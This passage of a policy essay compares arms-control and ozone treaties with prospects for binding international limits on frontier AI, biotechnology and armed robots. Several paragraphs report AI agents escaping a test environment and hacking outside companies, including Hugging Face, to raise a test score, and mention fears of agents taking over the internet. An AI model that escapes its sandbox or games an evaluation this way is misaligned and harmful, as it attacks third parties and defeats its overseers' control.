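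Industrial countries had enough reason of their own to ban CFCs, as Barrett argued, but other countries had less reason to join. Members banned CFC imports from non-members, and later banned CFC exports to them and imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both its supply and its export markets. Poorer members got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1991 a fund paid for by richer members covered their added costs of switching from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after negotiators agreed to create the fund. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles on environmental agreements and similarly concluded that success depends on tools other than rules and on attention to implementation.

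Companies mattered too. DuPont, an American firm and the largest producer of CFCs, opposed controls until 1986, then supported an international limit. It said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Only a few companies had the expertise to make the substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs, so the ban offered the main producers new business. Historians disagree about whether the prospect of new business or the growing scientific evidence did more to change DuPont's position.

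The protocol has no inspectors like those of the IAEA or the OPCW. Governments report production and trade, and scientists can check those reports against air measurements from monitoring stations, without entering a factory. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Using further measurements, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

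### Withdrawals and failures since 2025

Since 2025 several states have left arms control treaties or let them lapse. Lithuania's withdrawal from the 2008 convention on cluster munitions took effect in March 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, 2025). Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia then left the 1997 landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 (Dzheripa, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*, 2026), and Poland on 20 February. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

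All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving the landmine treaty. Russia, the United States and China had never joined it. Its members had accepted a limit that their most likely enemy had not, and those closest to Russia withdrew when an attack seemed more plausible. The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty instead, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

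New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads since 2011. The two governments inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026). They extended the treaty once, in 2021, but Russia suspended its part in the inspections after invading Ukraine, as Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) recounts. Vladimir Putin supported another extension, but Donald Trump refused, calling the treaty badly negotiated and saying he wanted a new one, which he hopes will include China.

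China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear warheads. It has just over 600, against more than 5,000 each for the other two, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Equal limits near China's level would require huge American and Russian cuts, while limits at current levels would lock in China's smaller arsenal. When New START expired, Washington and Moscow reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

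The NPT remains in force, and its members meet roughly every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, this time Iran. The United States insisted that the text single out Iran, and Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, according to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president said other sections were also in dispute. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a call for a successor to New START.

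A failed conference does not change any member's legal duties. The attacks on Iran may do more damage to the bargain, because governments now have to consider that opening their nuclear sites to inspectors may not protect those sites from being bombed.

### Which conditions the new technologies lack

The nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties all limited something that outside observers could measure, and all gave members access to technology or trade that non-members risked losing. The states and companies with the most to lose could also accept the limits, because the five nuclear powers kept their weapons, armies could fight without gas, and CFC producers had substitutes to sell. AI, biotechnology and robotics only partly meet these conditions.

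| Condition | Frontier AI | Biotechnology | Armed robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something outsiders can measure | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model | Very little, since samples are tiny and equipment is ordinary | Large vehicles, but not the software that makes them autonomous |
| Benefits that members can withhold from outsiders | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Made-to-order DNA, though from many suppliers | Few, since many parts are cheap and widely sold |
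| An acceptable alternative to what the treaty forbids | Less capable models, which may not satisfy states competing for the lead | Screened DNA, which meets most legitimate needs | Remote control, which an enemy can jam |

AI is most like the nuclear case in what inspectors could count and what members could withhold. It differs most from the ozone case in what the leading companies would have to give up. DuPont could expect to profit from a ban on its own product by selling a replacement, but the developer of a frontier model would have no obvious replacement to sell. An AI company can also move to a country with laxer rules. According to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), stricter inspection has not reduced membership in arms control treaties, partly because an army cannot do the same.

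For biotechnology, the burden of a limit may be a smaller problem than suppliers that don't follow it. Under a screening rule, most customers would still get the DNA they ordered, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that a supplier anywhere that did not screen could become a safe haven. The Montreal Protocol faced a similar danger from producers outside the treaty, but it could rely on trade restrictions and on monitoring stations that could detect the gases in the air.

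Armed robots have more in common with landmines. Willing states could ban autonomous weapons without the major military powers, but a member that feared invasion by a state outside the treaty would face the same choice as Finland and Poland.

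## How does growing economic and social power change the bargain?

As a technology becomes more valuable, a state gives up more by limiting it. Some people conclude that states will soon be giving up too much for any treaty to survive. Others reply that the same progress makes the technology more dangerous, so states also gain more by limiting it. Either side can be right, depending on whether the gains from using the technology grow faster than the gains from limiting it.

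In the earlier detection example, a state complied with a treaty if the chance of detection was above 0.4. The table uses different payoffs. "Caught" is a cheating state's payoff after the other parties respond.

| Case | Undetected cheating | Compliance | Caught | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 10 | −20 | 0.40 |
| Cheating becomes more valuable | 90 | 10 | −20 | 0.73 |
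| Restraint becomes more valuable too | 90 | 40 | −20 | 0.45 |
| Every payoff triples | 90 | 30 | −60 | 0.40 |

When undetected cheating is worth 90, the expected value of cheating is 90 − 110p, where p is the chance of being caught. This falls below 10, the value of mutual restraint, only if p exceeds about 0.73, so an even chance of detection is no longer enough to deter cheating. If the technology has also become so dangerous that mutual restraint is worth 40, the required chance of detection falls back to about 0.45. A cheat doesn't get this extra value because its own secret project brings the danger back.

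Growth therefore doesn't weaken a treaty if the value of restraint and the penalty for cheating keep pace. Raising the penalty alone could work in theory, but when cheating is worth 90 and compliance 10, the penalty would have to leave a cheat with −110 to bring the required chance back to 0.4. Governments never agreed on a penalty that would make North Korea give up its bomb, so they may struggle to impose one several times harsher on a leading AI power.

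These payoffs are the gains and losses leaders expect. Companies report their revenue every quarter, while experts still disagree about the danger, so leaders may notice the gains from racing sooner than the gains from restraint.

### What the three technologies are worth

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres. By the end of that year OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $20 billion. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that its rival Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a pitch to investors rather than a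 forecast, and equals about a quarter of the world's annual output.

Estimates of biotechnology's economic size depend on what they include. The US National Academies put the American bioeconomy, including engineered crops and biological drugs, at about $960 billion in 2016, or 5% of national output. In 2025 a commission set up by Congress urged the government to spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years to stay ahead of China.

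The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and about 4.7 million in use worldwide. Humanoid robots are a much smaller business, with about 13,000 shipped in 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated. Demand for military robots is growing faster than one would expect from these civilian figures. Ukraine said it made more than two million drones in 2024, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget.

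A treaty may cost a large industry little if it forbids only a small part of what the industry does. A ban on making viruses spread more easily would affect almost no drugs or crops, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect factory robots. A cap on AI training, however, would restrict the leading companies' main product, so the figures for AI are a better guide to how much resistance a treaty would meet.

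### How the stakes become political pressure

Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI were a "trap". Lobbying is one way the trap can work. A political fund called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, announced in 2025 that it had more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

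Governments have their own reasons to avoid slowing AI development, including tax revenue and economic growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Some of that money would have gone elsewhere without AI, so the figure overstates how much growth a limit would prevent. But a politician who supported a limit might still be blamed for a recession.

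Military uses give governments a reason to protect particular companies and to control them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let its AI run fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company that wanted to accept limits could therefore face pressure from its own government.

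Dependence on AI also makes limits harder to impose. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that as federal agencies build AI into their work, they will have more reason to protect its suppliers, which could become "too big to fail". Businesses that reorganise around AI will have similar reasons, although a cap on new training would let them keep the models they already use. Workers who expect AI to replace them may want limits instead.

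Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. This concentration would give a regulator fewer companies to watch, but each would have more money and influence to fight a rule it disliked. Similarly, two leading powers can negotiate more easily than fifty states, but other governments may fear that the two will divide the benefits between themselves.

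### Companies that ask for limits

Some of the people with most to gain from AI have asked governments to prepare to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible. It does not ask for a slowdown now. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that companies are close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun human control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

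OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's signed it, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been unaware of it or preferred to keep quiet.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment. They hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

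In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, and the incident was one of his two reasons. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that developers would lose no commercial advantage by coordinating their pace, and that the United States would keep its lead.

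Amodei was describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company would be willing to slow down if the others did. He has not extended the argument to a complete halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. UA.News reports that he did announce a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model, although smaller experiments would continue. This shows that a company will accept some delay without a treaty, but six weeks is a small concession compared with a lasting cap.

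Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has reason to move at a safe pace because it faces "significant liability" for harm, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for months without asking others to do the same. Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* reports another reason he gave, that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions.

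Those incentives are real, but weaker when the victims are not customers, as in the Hugging Face attack. Liability is also a poor deterrent to catastrophe, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. If Zuckerberg is right, however, companies could reduce much of the ordinary risk without waiting for governments, and a treaty could focus on the rare disasters that courts and customers cannot deter.

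### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The American Conservative argues that testing and auditing rules would burden new companies more than rich ones, and that a joint slowdown would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending without fear of falling behind. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's costs grew faster than its revenue. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He doubts that evaluators could stay independent if the companies paid them well, or compete for talent if they didn't. He says bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them.

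Even willing companies may limit what evaluators see. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because they want to protect intellectual property. A similar trade-off between verification and secrecy leads states to refuse arms inspections.

Companies also risk breaking competition law if they slow down together. In September 2026 four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says they built the case from the companies' public statements. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests lawful but a pact between rivals to slow innovation much riskier, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).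 Companies have asked for an exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A treaty enacted through national law would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the state rather than making a deal with its competitors.

A company's self-interest in supporting a limit is not enough reason to reject it. DuPont expected to profit from the ban on CFCs, and the ban still protected the ozone layer. It is more useful to ask whom each rule would restrain. A cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the leading companies, while a fixed auditing cost would burden small companies more. Amodei's November principles include testing requirements and speed limits, so they could help or hurt Anthropic depending on the details.

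But even a cap that restrains the leaders may preserve their lead, which gives countries that are behind a reason to refuse it. China, for example, has refused to join nuclear limits while its arsenal is smaller than the leaders'. Chinese state media have already called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

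### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

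Poll answers about AI depend on the choices offered. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed, 47% wanted to slow it for the same purpose, 14% wanted to continue at the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of voters in another poll backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Some people who prefer a slowdown may support a pause when asked about a single bill.

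These questions concern American policy, and people who support national rules may not support a treaty. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race, but 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. A treaty that bound both countries might satisfy people who hold both views. But pollsters would need to ask whether people would still support a treaty if it meant inspections of American data centres or slower growth.

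### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Amodei's explanation of why he did not support a pause in 2023 illustrates the early problem. He writes that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Three years later, researchers have more to study, but companies have far more to lose, which is the late problem. The early problem also remains, because the danger threshold is still unknown.

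Scientists set limits on some biotechnology research early. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California. They relaxed many of the rules as evidence grew that the work was safer than they had feared. But no large industry depended on the experiments yet, and the researchers were a fairly small community. Humanoid robots may still be at a similar stage, with few in use and little evidence about the harm they could do.

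Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. A treaty can follow this advice by setting up inspections and a decision procedure early, then, like the Montreal Protocol, tightening or loosening its limits as evidence arrives. The July letter calls for something similar. But states may agree to these arrangements and never use them, because limits will cost more by the time the evidence arrives.

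### Sharing benefits to win consent

States that would lose from a limit may accept it in return for a share of what the technology produces. The nuclear treaty offered such states civilian nuclear technology, and the ozone treaty offered them money to switch to new chemicals. An AI treaty could offer states access to advanced models, computing power or part of the revenue if they agreed not to train dangerous systems of their own.

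Such payments reduce the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, but by less than one might expect. Suppose cheating is worth 90 to a state, compliance is worth 10, and members offer the state benefits worth 30. Compliance is now worth 40, but undetected cheating is worth 120 because a secret cheat collects the benefits too. If the benefits stop when the state is caught, leaving it with −20 as before, the required chance of detection is about 0.57. This is lower than the 0.73 required without the benefits, but higher than the 0.45 required when the extra 30 comes from avoiding a danger that cheating would bring back.

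The promise must also be believable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After that order, a government may prefer a weaker model it controls to a stronger one that Washington can switch off. Sharing physical chips would be harder to reverse, but it would give the recipient the means to break the treaty.

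China is the hardest state to win over in this way because it is a competitor and can build its own models. It would probably value access to advanced chips most, but Amodei wants to keep American export controls on them even while seeking agreement with Beijing. Those controls may protect the lead that makes an American slowdown politically possible, but they also rule out one of the few offers that could persuade China to slow down too.

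Benefit-sharing may be easier in biotechnology, where states need things from one another. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, complaining that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. In 2025 the organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement under which countries would share samples and, in return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic. Members left the detailed terms to a later annex. Negotiators have less to offer on armed robots, because a state can buy most of the parts on the open market and a state that fears invasion will want the weapons themselves.

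## How far have governments got with binding rules on AI?

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a company or government may build. States have negotiated one treaty on AI, but it has yet to take effect. The strictest rules for frontier AI are in domestic law, above all the European Union's. The United States and China have started to discuss the risks, but neither has promised the other that it will restrain its developers.

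| Instrument | Who made the commitment | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | The EU and 20 states have signed | A treaty, but not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | The EU, for companies that serve its market | Binding law, with fines |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN member states | Advice and discussion only |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 political leaders | None |
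| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Announced, with no treaty text |
| US–China understanding on military AI | The two presidents | Spoken only |
| White House Accord | The US president and six companies | Voluntary |

### A treaty about rights

The Council of Europe's 46 members spent two years working on the AI convention with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted it in May 2024. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must make AI systems transparent enough to oversee, hold someone accountable for harm, and assess risks before and during use. It must also protect elections and courts from AI that would undermine them. For example, a city that used AI to decide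 who received housing benefit would have to keep enough records for a rejected applicant to contest the decision.

The clause in the convention that comes closest to a prohibition requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. A government that makes this assessment and decides against a ban has complied. The convention does not limit training compute or ban any type of model.

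Negotiators won wide support partly by leaving a lot to each government. The United States and several others wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, so negotiators compromised by letting each party decide how to deal with private firms. That freedom and the national security exemption matter greatly for frontier AI, because private companies build the models and intelligence agencies are among their customers.

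The convention has no inspectors to check what governments report about their own conduct. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The convention also has no sanctions. Hoffman and colleagues found that sanctions were the only design feature that improved results outside trade and finance.

Supporters of a weak first treaty can point to the ozone agreements. The 1985 ozone convention didn't limit any chemicals, but it gave states a place to negotiate, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits. States could strengthen the AI convention in the same way. The comparison is weaker on membership, because the main CFC-producing countries took part in the ozone talks from early on. China has not signed the AI convention, and the United States signed under President Biden, whose successor opposes international regulation of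 AI.

States are still signing the convention. Armenia signed in January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). The European Parliament approved the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports. But even if the four missing ratifications had arrived at the end of October, the convention would not have entered into force until February 2027 because of the three-month wait.

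### Why EU law has more force

The EU's AI Act does much more to constrain the companies that build frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to withdraw them from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

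An American company may find it cheaper to run the same tests for all its customers than to maintain a separate European version, so the Act can influence conduct well outside Europe. But no other government has promised to enforce the Act, and a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties depend mainly on a company putting a model on the market, so they may not cover a model used only inside an American laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment.

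Other binding rules are also domestic. California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. China regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and said in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. A treaty can build on national laws like these, since governments would need similar laws to carry it out. But they do little to reassure a rival, because the government that passed them can repeal them on its own.

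### What the United Nations has set up

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's opportunities and risks without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested groups, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make rules. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour.

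The panel could still make a treaty easier to reach by reducing uncertainty about where the danger begins. Such uncertainty undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. If scientists from rival countries agreed on which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, governments would find it harder to assume that the danger threshold is still far away. The panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, covers AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

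On the same day, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders back it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remains open.

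The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. It also urges UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. The call doesn't propose a slowdown outright, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, and it names no thresholds.

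The three proposed functions would need very different amounts of power. The General Assembly could ask an institution to publish standards or call a meeting, and states could ignore both. Verification is harder because the Assembly cannot force a state to admit inspectors. States would have to consent by treaty, as they do for the IAEA, or the Security Council would have to impose inspections. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto this, and at least four have not endorsed the call.

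Even the meetings would depend on someone noticing that a model had crossed a threshold. The developer would normally know first. But Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal. An institution that relied on companies to report this could therefore find out too late, even if they were honest. An institution with its own evaluators might find out sooner, but it would need access that companies have so far been slow to grant.

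### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Before 2026 the main understanding between the US and China on AI concerned nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Wider talks began in September 2026, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round in the US.

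Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said both leaders had agreed to use the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua instead wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout.

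Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually mean systems far more capable than people. The difference does no harm in a dialogue, but in a treaty it could leave unclear whether a promise to control superintelligence covers every chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet.

An incident channel is modest, but states have turned similar arrangements into binding law before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986. Governments accept such duties fairly easily, because giving a warning requires little of them and may prevent a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

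The AI channel first needs a definition of an incident. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the two sides should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. An AI agent that broke into a hospital network in the other country would presumably count. One that escaped its test environment and did no damage might be an equally important warning, but a government would be reluctant to report it because doing so could show a rival what the system can do.

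The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade talks. But in December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

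### A spoken promise on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

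A spoken promise can bind a state, but only if the state meant to be bound. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. Neither government has described the Shenzhen understanding as a legal commitment.

Its scope is also uncertain. If people must take part in every military decision, navies could not let their ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, as some already do. If the promise covers only "major" actions, it probably allows those guns and might allow many drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

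Human involvement may also be minimal in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Negotiators in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have struggled with the same problem for years.

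The understanding is still useful as a public standard, because if either country announced that it had handed such decisions to AI, the other could accuse it of breaking its word. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why Washington refuses to slow down

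At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. His government will therefore discuss risks with China but rejects outside rules that could slow American companies.

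The Trump administration has two main reasons for ruling out limits. Trump says AI is bringing extraordinary prosperity, which limits could destroy. According to TechRadar, Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. If China would secretly break any agreement, an American slowdown would give up that lead without making anyone safer. This is a serious argument against slowing down alone or trusting China to comply, but it is weaker against a limit that both sides could verify. A government that rules out limits in advance has little reason to find out whether verification is possible.

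At home, the Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It isn't a treaty, since only one of the signatories represents a state. If the companies give the auditors enough access, the audits could still produce the kind of records that a later law or treaty would need.

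### Control without a slowdown in Beijing

Chinese leaders speak more warmly of international rules. Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, and in July he said that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He has also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and offered to help poorer countries use it. This position lets China present itself as the generous alternative to the United States. Wider sharing of AI also helps China because the United States is trying to hold it back with export controls.

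People can support rules on AI without wanting to slow its development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal presents their remarks as a reply to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives have called for pacing AI development. Both men are senior advisers and researchers, so their remarks are good evidence of the debate in China but are not government commitments.

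Gao left some room for agreement by saying that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. The two proposals overlap, since an AI system that redesigns itself could change its goals. Beijing might therefore accept a narrow limit on such systems more readily than a cap on all large training runs, which would keep China behind the United States. But the narrow limit would be harder to verify, because counting chips would not be enough.

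### The countries outside the two-power talks

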